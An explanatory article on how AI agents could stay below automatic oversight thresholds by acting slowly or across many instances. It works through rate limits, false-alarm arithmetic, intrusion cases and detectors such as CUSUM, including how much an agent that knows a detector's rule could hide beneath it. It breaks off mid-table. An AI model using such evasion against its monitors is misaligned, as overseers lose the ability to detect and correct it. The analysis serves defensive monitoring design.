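# How AI agents could stay below automatic thresholds by acting slowly or through many instances

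## Automatic thresholds and why overseers rely on them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It may read files, run commands, send messages or place orders. Organisations seldom run just one agent. Each running copy of the model is an instance, with its own session, account or sandbox (a computing environment closed off from the rest of the network). Two chat windows open on the same model are two instances, and a company with one working agent can easily start a hundred more. The people responsible for what the agents do, their overseers, cannot read all of this activity as it happens, so they rely on automatic thresholds. A machine counts something, such as deletions per hour, and blocks the activity, slows it down or raises an alarm when the count exceeds a fixed value.

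Such limits cost little to run, operate day and night, and work well against faults and clumsy attacks. But someone who knows about a limit can stay below it by working slowly or by dividing the work among several accounts so that no single account stands out. Network intruders and financial market manipulators did both long before AI agents existed, and an agent that knew enough about its surroundings could do the same. How much harm it could do depends largely on how the overseers designed the limit.

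### Why people cannot watch every action

An alternative to an automatic threshold is to have a person approve each step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this fails in practice. An agent generates intermediate steps faster than a user can meaningfully review them, and there is a lot to review in each, including the model's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the inputs it passes to them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other programs. Users who must repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, further weakens their oversight. So does an effect that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as an automated system does more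 by itself, and so are less ready when something goes wrong.

Their position paper relies on earlier research into automation and on programmers' accounts of their own work, but other writers reach the same view from different directions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, says that agents are difficult to monitor in real time when they act at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another, and warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies two strains on oversight that remain even when an organisation has full control of its system: the volume of activity, and reasoning that is hard to follow because it is scattered over many handoffs between agents. Reviewing the record afterwards is also difficult. When over a thousand of OpenAI's agents coordinated in the 2026 intrusion at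 the AI company Hugging Face, investigators needed AI tools to make sense of the transcripts, according to ITWeb's *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*, an article by a security vendor.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, with monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight in between. It would also let overseers relax approval requirements for agents that have shown they are reliable. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it means that overseers rely more on automatic checks over time.

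*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) shows what those checks look like for agents that manage servers. Every agent and every session has a budget for tool calls, changes in a given period, the amount of text the model processes, and money. A circuit breaker, a threshold that halts all activity, trips when the agent has repeatedly failed to repair the same thing, when the system's rules have repeatedly blocked its requests, or when a change has not improved the problem that prompted it. The case then goes to a person, who sees only the cases that these automatic checks have selected.

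### The parts of a limit

A threshold is a fixed count or score above which a system reacts automatically. The login lockout is a familiar example. NIST, the American standards institute, requires a login system to disable a password or similar credential after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. It chose this limit as a compromise between the risk of a lucky guess and the trouble of restoring access for users who lock themselves out. Someone who makes 100 guesses at a six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it right.

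A window is the period over which a system counts events. The count either restarts when the period ends or drops old events as time passes. American stock exchanges use both kinds of window, according to the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. The market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500 share index with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time halts it for the rest of the day. Each morning the comparison restarts from the latest close, so a market that fell 6% a day for five days would lose about 27% without triggering a halt. For single stocks, the exchanges use a moving window that allows a stock to trade only within a band around its average price over the preceding five minutes.

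A threshold on the number of actions per time window is called a rate limit, and websites commonly use them. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the standard reply to a user who has sent "too many requests in a given amount of time", and gives the example of a site that allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour.

What happens when an action reaches a limit matters as much as where the limit is set. A gate checks an action before it takes effect and can block it. The price band is a gate, since a trade outside it does not happen. A detector checks the record of actions and raises an alarm, but doesn't block anything. For example, a company may have an alarm that goes off when an employee's computer uploads far more data than usual, but by the time anyone looks at the alarm, the data has left the company.

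A gate that allows 50 actions an hour limits the loss to what 50 actions an hour can do, even if nobody is awake. A detector sets no such limit, because the harm continues until somebody reads the alarm and stops the activity. But a gate stops honest work immediately whenever it wrongly blocks an action, so some security products have a trial mode that only logs what they would have blocked while operators adjust the settings. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* reserves its strictest gates for the most dangerous actions. In live systems, the agent can read freely, needs a person's approval to change anything, and cannot delete anything.

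The false alarm rate is how often a detector fires on harmless activity. For example, the upload alarm will fire when a video editor sends a finished film to a client. Tuning can't eliminate false alarms, and reducing them usually lets more harmful activity pass.

### Why the threshold cannot be very low

An agent could do harm while staying just under a limit, and some arithmetic shows why overseers cannot prevent this by lowering the limit until nothing harmful fits beneath it.

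Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, all honest. Each performs 100 actions an hour on average, and the hourly counts roughly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 20. The overseers set an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which is 160 actions. The chance that an honest account exceeds this threshold in a given hour is 0.00135, or about one in 740. The detector makes 10,000 × 24 = 240,000 comparisons a day, so the overseers get about 240,000 × 0.00135 = 324 false alarms a day.

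Moving the threshold changes the numbers steeply:

| Alarm fires above | Chance per honest account per hour | False alarms per day | Extra actions per hour that fit above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 (2 standard deviations) | 0.02275 | 5,460 | 40 |
| 160 (3) | 0.00135 | 324 | 60 |
| 180 (4) | 0.0000317 | about 8 | 80 |
| 200 (5) | 0.00000029 | about 1 in two weeks | 100 |

Reviewing 324 alarms at five minutes each takes 27 hours a day, more than three full shifts. If one account really is misbehaving and trips the alarm once, its alarm is one of 325, and the reviewers have by then learned from experience to expect false alarms. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the same decline for approval requests, where review quality falls when requests come too often or under time pressure. Lowering the threshold to 140 to be stricter would produce 5,460 alarms a day, and each would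 probably get less scrutiny.

The last column of the table shows the room that overseers leave for honest variation, which an evader can also use. With the threshold at 160, an account with an average workload can take 60 more actions in an hour without triggering an alert. Whether that matters depends on the type of action, because 60 extra file reads may be trivial but 60 extra payments may not be.

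An account that adds harmful work to its normal load sets off alarms more often. Suppose it adds 20 actions an hour and otherwise fluctuates like the other accounts. Its chance of exceeding 160 actions in an hour rises from 0.00135 to about 0.023, so it sets off an alarm about every two days instead of about once a month. Overseers would notice this if they tallied each account's alarms over several weeks, but not if they judged each alarm separately and closed it as one more busy hour.

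Thresholds are mostly harder to set in real systems than in this example. The idea of detecting intruders by their unusual behaviour goes back to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning in 1987. In *Statistical Problems with Statistical-based Intrusion Detection*, Heberlein (2007) warned that the statistics behind it can produce surprisingly many false alarms. Computer activity comes in bursts, so a monthly backup can trigger an alarm if the detector learned what is normal from only the previous three weeks. If large counts are more common than the bell curve predicts, 324 is an underestimate. Accounts also differ from one another, and a single threshold for all of them has to be higher than the activity of the busiest legitimate account. If that account reaches 400 actions an hour, an account that averages 20 can take 380 more without triggering an alarm.

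With gates, a low threshold causes a different problem: it can lock out legitimate users. If three wrong passwords locked an account permanently, any stranger could deliberately shut out its owner. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces a NIST requirement, notes that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because of this potential for denial of service.

### Who the evader is, and what decides how much slips through

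The arithmetic above is based on accounts whose behaviour does not depend on the threshold. A faulty program stuck in a loop behaves this way and will run into the limit, but an adversarial agent adjusts its behaviour to the limit. An agent may be adversarial because a hostile person directs it or because it pursues a goal of its own that its overseers do not share. The count looks the same in either case, but a hostile outsider's agents may arrive through accounts opened under false names, while an organisation's own agents usually run on machines that it controls and whose records it can keep.

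Against such an agent, three choices in the design of a limit decide how much harmful activity gets through.

Detectors differ in how far back they count. NIST's login rule and OWASP's *Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, an item from a widely used security checklist, both set a limit of 100 failed attempts on a single account. NIST's count has no time window. It continues until the account locks or the rightful user logs in, and after a login the system should disregard the earlier failures. OWASP's limit is hourly, so it permits up to 2,400 failures a day and 876,000 a year. A short window works against fast attacks but helps patient intruders, who may spread their work over months.

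Another choice is the unit that the system counts, which can be the single action, the session, the account or the whole fleet of agents. Nottingham and Fielding's standard deliberately leaves open how a server identifies a user and counts requests. A later draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, mentions limits per user, per network address and per geographic area. The choice matters greatly for agents because, if each instance has a budget of 20 changes an hour, fifty instances can make 1,000 changes an hour without any of them exceeding its budget. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends platform-wide limits on the number of sub-agents running at once and on their rate of requests, mainly to contain sub-agents that keep running after the agent in charge of them has stopped. Pooling extends the same idea to detectors by adding up the activity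 of several instances and testing the total.

The remaining choice is how much the watched party knows about the limit. Often it knows everything, for good reasons. The stock exchanges publish their percentages. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes a standard way for servers to announce their limits and a client's remaining allowance, so that well-behaved programs can pace themselves and avoid a refusal. A hostile program receives the same announcement. This weakens a gate fairly little, since the gate refuses the fifty-first request whether or not the sender expected it to. Detectors are weakened more, because they can only report an agent that crosses the limit, and an agent that knows the limit can stay below it.

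## Staying below a limit over time

When a time window ends, the count resets, but the effects of the actions usually remain. Someone who copied 99 customer records before ten o'clock still has them after ten, when the system will allow 99 more copies. This hardly matters where harm fades by itself. A rate limit protects a web server well, for example, because the server recovers from a busy hour. But the harm from stolen records and deleted files accumulates from one window to the next.

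### How much passes in a month

A limit of L actions per window of length W allows up to L × T/W actions over a period of length T. A limit of 100 requests an hour therefore allows up to 100 × 720 = 72,000 requests in 30 days. An account that makes 99 requests every hour never reaches the limit but still makes 71,280 requests in that time, only 1% fewer than the maximum.

Adding a cap of 500 requests a day limits the total over 30 days to 15,000, about a fifth of what the hourly limit alone would allow. The hourly limit is still useful because it prevents an account from using its whole daily allowance in a few minutes.

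The bound is the most actions that can get through a gate, or that can happen without a detector raising an alarm. To calculate the largest possible loss, overseers have to multiply the bound by the most harm a single action can do. If one request returns up to 50 customer records, 15,000 requests expose up to 750,000 records. Halving the number of records per request would reduce that loss as much as halving the limit, and might bother honest users less.

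Overseers choose L and W. They have much less control over T, which runs until somebody discovers the activity and stops it.

### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

A fixed window restarts at set times, for example on the hour. It takes the fewest resources to run because the system stores only one count per account. Its weakness is that an account can send two windows' worth of requests around a restart. With a limit of 100 an hour, it can make 100 requests just before eleven and 100 more just after, so 200 pass within minutes. But an honest user who reaches the limit at ten past eleven has to wait until noon.

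A sliding window counts the requests from the last sixty minutes each time a new one arrives, so no sixty-minute period can contain more than 100. The system has to store the time of every recent request, which for 10,000 accounts means up to a million entries. Over a month, though, a sliding window allows as many requests as a fixed one, because old requests still drop out of the count, just one at a time instead of all together.

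In a token bucket, tokens flow in at a constant rate until the bucket is full, and each request uses one. When the bucket is empty, the system delays or refuses the request. If the bucket holds b tokens and refills at rate r, at most b + rT requests can pass in time T, because the sender can start with a full bucket and then use every token that flows in, as a page from Emory University explains. Aboul-Magd uses this bound to describe network traffic in *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging*. A bucket that holds 100 tokens and refills at 100 an hour allows up to 200 requests in the first hour and 72,100 in 30 days.

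Token buckets need little storage because, as janert.me's *Traffic Shaping with the Token Bucket Algorithm* explains, the system can calculate the refill when a request arrives, using the time of the previous one. They also suit people who work in bursts, because a quiet hour restores the allowance. But legitimate traffic can still exceed the limit. Loyola University Chicago's *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* points out that a stream of packets can comply at one router and break the same limit at the next, because congestion on the way made the packets bunch up.

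These designs do little to limit the monthly total, which depends on the average rate they allow. Stacked limits restrict it more by applying several time windows at once. The table shows what each arrangement lets through.

| Limit | What the system stores per account | Most in any one hour | Most in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 100 an hour | one count | 200 | about 72,000 |
| Sliding window, 100 an hour | up to 100 times | 100 | 72,000 |
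| Token bucket of 100, refilling at 100 an hour | bucket content and last arrival | 200 | 72,100 |
| Sliding windows, 100 an hour and 500 a day | up to 500 times | 100 | 15,000 |
| The same, and 5,000 in 30 days | up to 5,000 times | 100 | 5,000 |

Thirty daily subtotals for each account would work nearly as well as 5,000 stored timestamps and take much less space. Restarting the long count on the first of each month would take even less space, but it would bring back the problem at the boundary. An account could make 5,000 requests in the last ten days of one month and another 5,000 in the first ten days of the next, for a total of 10,000 in 20 days.

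The bigger drawback of stacked limits is that they also block honest heavy users. Someone who makes 60 requests an hour stays well below the hourly limit but reaches the daily cap after eight hours and twenty minutes. Someone who makes 300 requests every working day stays within both limits but uses up the monthly allowance on the seventeenth working day. Overseers can give such users higher caps, but an intruder who takes over one of their accounts then gets the higher caps too.

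Exceeding a detector's limit on the long count only triggers a review, so overseers can set that limit lower. But the alarm may come late. An intruder who makes 500 requests a day takes ten days to reach a limit of 5,000. Tests such as CUSUM, which add up small excesses over time, can often raise the alarm sooner.

### Few guesses per account

Midnight Blizzard is a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2024) said in its first notice that the group began attacking its corporate systems in late November 2023 and that it detected the attack on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks later. The group got in by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts instead of many passwords on one.

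Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the hacking group Midnight Blizzard guessed passwords for a limited number of accounts, making few attempts on each to avoid detection and the blocks that follow many failures. The group also sent its traffic through household internet connections, which made counting attempts by network address nearly useless. One guess eventually opened an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity.

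The group's actions after it gained access led to its detection. From the test account, it took over an old test application with wide permissions, created more applications and gave itself a role that allows access to mailboxes. Microsoft's investigators identified the attack by reviewing activity on the interface that programs use to read mail, along with audit logs and their existing knowledge of the group's habits. Several of the alerts Microsoft recommends in the same document cover this later stage, such as one for an application that suddenly reads many more emails than before.

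An attack can be large overall even when it makes few login attempts on each account. Microsoft's *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (2024) reports that the volume of password spraying rose as much as tenfold in February 2024, from a January level the company already called large.

NIST's count of failed logins has no time window, so it might have helped, but it stops slow guessing only if the rightful user does not log in and reset it between guesses. When Microsoft looked at password guessing from another network, made up of hijacked home and small-office connections, it found only one attempt per account per day in about 80% of cases. At that rate, the count would never get past one or two on an account whose owner logs in every morning. It would keep growing on an account that nobody uses, though a group that makes only a few attempts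 might still stop well short of the limit of 100. The lack of a second proof of identity probably mattered more, and Microsoft says its current rules would require one.

### Small pieces of stolen data

Intruders who steal data have to send it out of the network, and many organisations set an alert on large outgoing transfers. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue of intruders' techniques called ATT&CK. Its entry T1030, *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017, last revised September 2026), describes intruders who send data in fixed-size chunks or keep packets below a certain size, possibly to avoid such alerts.

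Suppose an alert fires when a single transfer exceeds 1 GB. A hundred transfers of 900 MB would carry 90 GB out of the network without triggering it, because the system checks each transfer separately. A daily total for each machine would make the 90 GB obvious if it all left in one day. Spread over three months, however, it would come to about 1 GB a day, which would look like ordinary work on many machines.

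MITRE's entry lists more than twenty groups, programs and campaigns, but not all of them are evidence of evasion. The group LuminousMoth split archives to get around a size limit, and the theft program StealBit has a transfer rate setting for avoiding detection. Other programs on the list hide data in queries to the internet's address system. Each query holds only a few characters, so these programs would have to split the data even if no one monitored transfer sizes.

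The entry also leaves out how the victims discovered these thefts. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Data Transfer Size Limits and Chunked Exfiltration* (2025) suggests looking for connections that send equally sized pieces at equal intervals, especially from programs that don't normally use the network. This pattern is a fairly weak clue by itself, since backup programs also send equal blocks on a schedule, and an intruder could vary the sizes, as LunarWeb, another program in the catalogue, already does. This detector also has a time window, because the overseers still have to choose the period over which to look for repetition.

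### Slow scans

A port scan searches for a way into a system by trying to connect to many machines, or to many numbered entry points (ports) on one machine, and noting which answer. The classic detector counts how many different destinations each source contacts within a time window, so a scanner can evade it by waiting longer between attempts. A threshold low enough to catch slow scanners also flags many legitimate computers that contact a lot of destinations or have trouble connecting.

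Wei, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *immUNITY*, examined fifteen minutes of traffic from a Japanese internet backbone in December 2024 and classified 71% of the 13.7 million connections as scans, which carried only 17% of the packets. A scanning connection typically had one or two packets, whereas legitimate connections averaged at least 46. Monitors that look for heavy traffic count packets or bytes per connection, so they miss most scans.

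Counting failed connections per source works better for this purpose. Wei and colleagues used the rules of Zeek, a widely used intrusion detection program, which flag a source only after multiple failures. Their own system, immUNITY, applies similar rules at much higher speeds and correctly identified 99% of the scanning sources in an American trace from 2019.

That result mainly concerns scans that are small per connection, and slow scans are harder to detect. The test treated Zeek's labels as the correct answers, so the 99% does not cover scanners too slow for Zeek's rules. In the Japanese trace, another 24% of connections were incomplete but came from sources with too few failures to count as scanners. Many were probably innocent, but someone who probes once an hour would also be in that group, and fifteen minutes of traffic is too little to distinguish the two.

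Network detectors use short windows partly because memory is limited. Wei and colleagues' switch handles 1.6 terabits per second on each of its processing pipelines, but each pipeline has at most 6.9 megabytes of memory for tracking connections. They recognise harmless connections early and forward them without further analysis, which leaves more memory for the uncertain ones. Of 96 gigabits of traffic per second, only 0.14 had to go to a slower network card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Overseers of AI agents could similarly keep short records of routine actions and long records of the few that could do lasting harm.

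### Low average traffic

Denial-of-service attacks overload a system so that legitimate users cannot reach it. They usually flood it with traffic, which monitors detect easily. Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003), in *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks*, showed that short bursts can do much the same damage at a low average rate. The attack exploits TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic used at the time. A TCP sender that loses many packets at once treats the loss as a sign of congestion, pauses for a second or more and tries again. If another burst arrives at that moment, the sender pauses again. The attacker can therefore keep victims from sending data most of the time, using short bursts separated by longer periods of silence.

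In one experiment, the researchers attacked a download in Zurich from a computer in Lausanne. The download's speed fell from 9.8 to 1.2 megabits per second, while the attacking computer sent only 0.9 on average. In simulations, they tested a router program that identifies senders who use too much of the link. It failed to stop the attack when the bursts were timed to do the most damage, because it measured traffic over periods much longer than a burst. Measuring over shorter periods would have revealed the bursts, but the program would also have flagged many legitimate connections, which send in bursts too.

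Here the average stayed low because the defender's window was too long, whereas in the password and data theft cases harm accumulated across windows that were too short. Overseers therefore need to monitor several time scales at once, as with stacked limits, although short windows produce more false alarms and long ones require more storage.

Kuzmanovic and Knightly ran the attack themselves, so their work shows that it was possible in 2003 but not how often it happened. *Rethinking Denial-of-Service* (2025) still lists low-rate attacks among those meant to evade defences based on traffic volume. One of its examples is Slowloris, which sends web requests very slowly, in fragments, so that the server keeps many connections open while it waits for the rest. Traffic stays low, but counting the unfinished requests and measuring how long each has been open would quickly reveal the problem.

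### How long intruders stay

The bound L × T/W depends on the detection delay T, and surveys of real intrusions give some idea of how large T can get. Security firms report dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, which is close to T. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response company Mandiant, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the 2025 investigations it covers, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and the same for cases involving North Koreans who had got themselves hired as remote IT workers.

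An intruder held to 100 requests an hour could make 33,600 of them in 14 days and 292,800 in 122 days. The daily cap of 500 would reduce these totals to 7,000 and 61,000.

An intruder can go undetected for a long time without deliberately working slowly. Mandiant attributes many of the longest stays to poor visibility, because the intruders settled on routers and similar devices that do not run the usual monitoring software, or used legitimate passwords and built-in tools. An intruder on an unmonitored device has no need to work slowly. In ransomware cases, 44% of victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers, so their dwell time partly reflects when the attackers chose to reveal themselves and demand payment. The figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions.

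Deleting logs after a fixed time can also create a window, because a detector cannot add up events whose records are gone. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders using a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. An organisation with 90-day logs would have lost the record of how the intruders got in about ten months before discovering them.

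### What slowness costs the intruder

Some goals can't be reached slowly, because passwords change, software updates fix security holes, and stolen plans go out of date. At one attempt every five minutes, a scan of all 65,536 ports on a single machine would take more than seven months. Waiting is easier for an AI agent than for a human intruder, but a plan that runs for months has to continue after the agent's session ends, and perhaps after the model is replaced. The agent would have to store the plan somewhere, and overseers might find it there.

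Each extra day also gives people another chance to discover the activity by other means, such as an audit, a tip from another company or a colleague noticing something odd. Outsiders were the first to alert the victim in 34% of Mandiant's cases.

A rough calculation shows how much slowing an intruder down can raise the chance of discovering it. Suppose an intruder needs 15,000 requests. At a steady pace, this takes 30 days under a cap of 500 a day, and 90 days with an added cap of 5,000 per 30 days. Suppose also that the chance of discovery is the same every day. If half of all intruders are discovered within 14 days, 23% would last 30 days, but only about 1% would last 90. If it takes 122 days to discover half of them, 84% would last 30 days and 60% would last 90.

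So the same monthly cap stops nearly all intruders in an organisation that discovers them quickly, but fewer than half in one that does not. The calculation also assumes that working more slowly does not make an intruder harder to discover on any given day. That is plausible if discovery comes from an outside tip or a scheduled audit of permissions, but much less so if it comes from detectors that react to the amount of activity.

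## Detectors that accumulate evidence

An alarm that checks each hour separately misses most of the evidence about a slow intruder. Suppose an account's hourly action counts follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average fires when a count exceeds 130. An honest account has a 0.00135 chance of exceeding that in any given hour. The average wait for a false alarm is 1 divided by that chance, or about 741 hours, according to the rule in *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistical software maker SigmaXL.

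Suppose an adversarial agent controls the account and adds 5 harmful actions every hour. The average rises to 105, so the limit is 2.5 standard deviations above it, and the chance of an alarm in a given hour rises to 0.0062. The first alarm comes after 161 hours on average, and by then the agent has taken about 805 harmful actions.

The counts would have revealed the agent much sooner. An honest account exceeds 100 actions in half of all hours, while this one does so in about 69% of them. Over 161 hours, that is about 111 hours above 100 actions instead of 80. An honest account would have that many in only about one in a million such periods, even though hardly any of those hours looks unusual by itself.

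### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to use such evidence as it arrives. His sequential test compares two explanations, for example that the account averages 100 actions an hour (honest) or 105 (with the agent). After each hour, the overseers calculate how likely that hour's count is with the agent, relative to without it. A count of 110 is about 1.45 times as likely with the agent, and a count of 95 only 0.69 times as likely. They keep a running product of these ratios. They conclude that the agent is there if the product rises above an upper limit, and that the account is honest if it falls below a lower one. Otherwise they wait for another hour's count.

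The limits depend only on the error rates the overseers will accept. For a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 99% chance of detection, the upper limit is 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the lower limit is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01.

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, applied Wald's test to port scans in a method called the threshold random walk. It records whether an outside computer succeeds each time it tries to connect to a new machine on the network. They assumed that legitimate users succeed 80% of the time and scanners only 20%, because scanners do not know which addresses are in use. A failure is then four times as likely from a scanner, so each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4. Three failures in a row bring the ratio to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256, past the limit of 99. Some of a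 scanner's attempts succeed, so the expected number of attempts before detection is 5.4.

The researchers tested this on 24 hours of traffic from each of two research laboratories. At the larger one, they compared it with two intrusion detection programs, Bro (the former name of Zeek) and Snort:

| | Share of scanners found | Share of alarms that were correct | Average number of machines contacted before the alarm |
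|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold random walk | 96% | 96% | 4 |
| Bro, flagging sources after 20 machines | 15% | 100% | 21 |
| Snort, flagging 5 machines within 60 seconds | 13% | 62% | 14 |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method. The researchers had no independent list of scanners, so they added to the known ones every source whose connections mostly failed, the same property their test measures. They admit that this is "nearly circular". But the method also found every scanner that Bro found, after far fewer connection attempts.

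The threshold random walk counts attempts without a time window, so a scanner that waits an hour between them gains nothing as long as the system keeps its record of earlier attempts. But the test on real traffic covered only a day, so it does not show how well this works over months.

The test also takes longer when scanners and honest users behave more alike. If 40% of scanners' connections succeeded, the expected number of attempts the test needs would rise from 5.4 to 11.8. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) reexamined the problem in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* because machines and services come and go on many networks, so honest users' connections are likely to fail more often. A scanner could also raise its success rate by connecting to servers it already knows. Jung and colleagues suggest giving less weight to successful connections that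 don't fit the habits of legitimate users.

Harm continues while a detector accumulates evidence. In *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004) therefore combined a sequential test with a limit on the rate of new connections. The limit was meant to slow worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) until the test identified them.

### CUSUM

Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision. In Jung and colleagues' trial, the program stopped checking a source once the test had found it harmless, so it would have missed a source that turned hostile later. This is a serious gap for deployed agents, which may behave well for months before their behavior changes.

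The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, closes this gap. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011), in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, describe it as Wald's test with a restart. Whenever the evidence falls to the lower limit, the test begins again, so it never clears an account for good. The rule is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h.

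Here x(t) is how far the count in hour t lies above the average, in standard deviations. The allowance k is an amount of excess that the test forgives every hour, and h is the threshold for the running sum S. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the overseers subtract 102.5 from each hour's count, add the result to the sum, replace a negative sum with zero, and raise an alarm when the sum passes 80. Six hours might look like this:

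| Hour | Count | Count minus 102.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | +5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 94 | −8.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | +9.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 103 | +0.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 99 | −3.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 117 | +14.5 | 21 |

An honest account's sum falls by 2.5 an hour on average, so it keeps returning to zero. With the agent, the sum rises by 2.5 an hour on average and eventually reaches 80. Without k, an honest account's sum would wander upward by chance and cause many false alarms. A common choice for k is half the excess the overseers most want to catch, as 0.25 is here. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays every real alarm. The documentation of SAS, a statistics program, describes choosing h and k together so that the average wait for an alarm is long for normal activity and short after a shift.

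A formula by the statistician David Siegmund gives these waits approximately:

average wait ≈ (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)

Here d is the average excess, in standard deviations, minus k, and b is h + 1.166. The 1.166 is added because the sum moves in hourly jumps and usually lands somewhat above the threshold.

For the honest account, d = 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 and b = 9.166, so 2db = −4.583. The formula gives (97.8 − 4.583 − 1)/0.125, or about 738 hours between false alarms, nearly the same as the simple alarm's 741. With the agent's 5 extra actions an hour, d = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and 2db = 4.583. The alarm then takes (0.01 + 4.583 − 1)/0.125, or about 29 hours, to go off. By then the agent has taken about 145 harmful actions, compared with 805 under the simple alarm.

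The advantage depends on how much the agent adds:

| Extra actions per hour | Alarm at 130: average wait | Harmful actions by then | CUSUM: average wait | Harmful actions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 391 hours | 782 | 117 hours | 234 |
| 5 | 161 hours | 805 | 29 hours | 145 |
| 10 | 44 hours | 440 | 11 hours | 113 |
| 20 | 6.3 hours | 126 | 5.1 hours | 101 |
| 30 | 2 hours | 60 | 3.3 hours | 98 |

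CUSUM is much better at detecting small excesses, but the simple alarm detects large ones faster. Overseers can run both, but they will get more false alarms in total.

### What an agent that knows the rule can still do

The 29-hour figure applies to an agent that adds 5 actions an hour regardless of the running sum. An agent that could work out the sum would hold back whenever it came close to 80. CUSUM would still limit this agent, because each hour changes the sum by at least that hour's count minus 102.5. Over n hours, the counts can therefore exceed the usual total by at most 80 + 2.5n without an alarm. In 30 days that is 80 + 2.5 × 720 = 1,880 extra actions, compared with up to 30 × 720 = 21,600 under the alarm at 130.

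Cárdenas and colleagues derived this bound for industrial control systems, where an attacker forges sensor readings to make the controller do the wrong thing. An attacker who distorts a reading by the same amount at each of n steps can stay hidden only if that amount is at most h/n + k, so a longer attack must be weaker at each step.

They tested the idea on a simulated chemical reactor that normally runs at a pressure of 2,700 kilopascals and becomes unsafe above 3,000. When an attacker forged a very low pressure reading and nothing checked it, the pressure passed 3,000 after about 20 hours. They then added a model that predicts what each of three sensors should report, and ran a CUSUM on the differences between its predictions and the readings. In 1,000 attack-free runs of 40 hours, this detector raised no false alarms.

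Next they gave the simulated attacker full knowledge of the model and the limits, and let each attack run for 20 hours. It evaded the detector, but the pressure stayed in the safe range. Attacking as hard as possible from the start achieved little, because the reactor had barely begun to respond when the sum reached its threshold. The most effective attacks began with tiny changes and made larger ones towards the end.

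This is a favourable case because the reactor responds slowly and follows its model closely, and the researchers warn that many large plants are less resilient. But it shows that a useful way to choose a threshold is to start from the harm an undetected attacker could do and check that the system can withstand it.

In the same experiment, the controller responded to each alarm by replacing the suspicious reading with the model's estimate until a person could investigate. With thresholds at a tenth of their earlier values, false alarms became common, yet the pressure never rose above 2,794 kilopascals. Overseers can use a more sensitive detector if the automatic response does little damage when the alarm is false.

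Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) reviewed earlier detectors in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* and found that the vast majority judged each measurement separately. They argue that the number of attacks a detector catches is a poor measure of how good it is, because it is easy to invent attacks that any detector would catch. They instead assume an attacker who always stays hidden, and compare how much harm that attacker can do under each detector at a given rate of false alarms. Detectors that took past measurements into account allowed less harm.

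One of their examples comes from a room-sized water treatment plant used for testing, where a pump adds acid whenever the water is not acidic enough. The researchers made the pump keep running after a command to stop, while it reported that it had stopped. They had set both kinds of detector to the same false alarm rate, and only the one with memory raised an alarm. Both detectors raised an alarm when the researchers forged the acidity reading instead.

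### How the hidden total grows with time

The bound of 80 + 2.5n still grows linearly with time, because CUSUM discounts 2.5 actions every hour. A test that discounts none and keeps all the data can do better in the long run.

Suppose the overseers add up all the counts over n hours and compare the total with the expected 100n. Random ups and downs partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only 10√n. A three-sigma test fires when the total exceeds 100n by more than 30√n. The agent can therefore hide 300 actions in 100 hours, but only ten times as many, 3,000, in 10,000 hours (about 14 months).

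| Period | Most extra actions under the alarm at 130 | Under CUSUM | Under a three-sigma test of the total |
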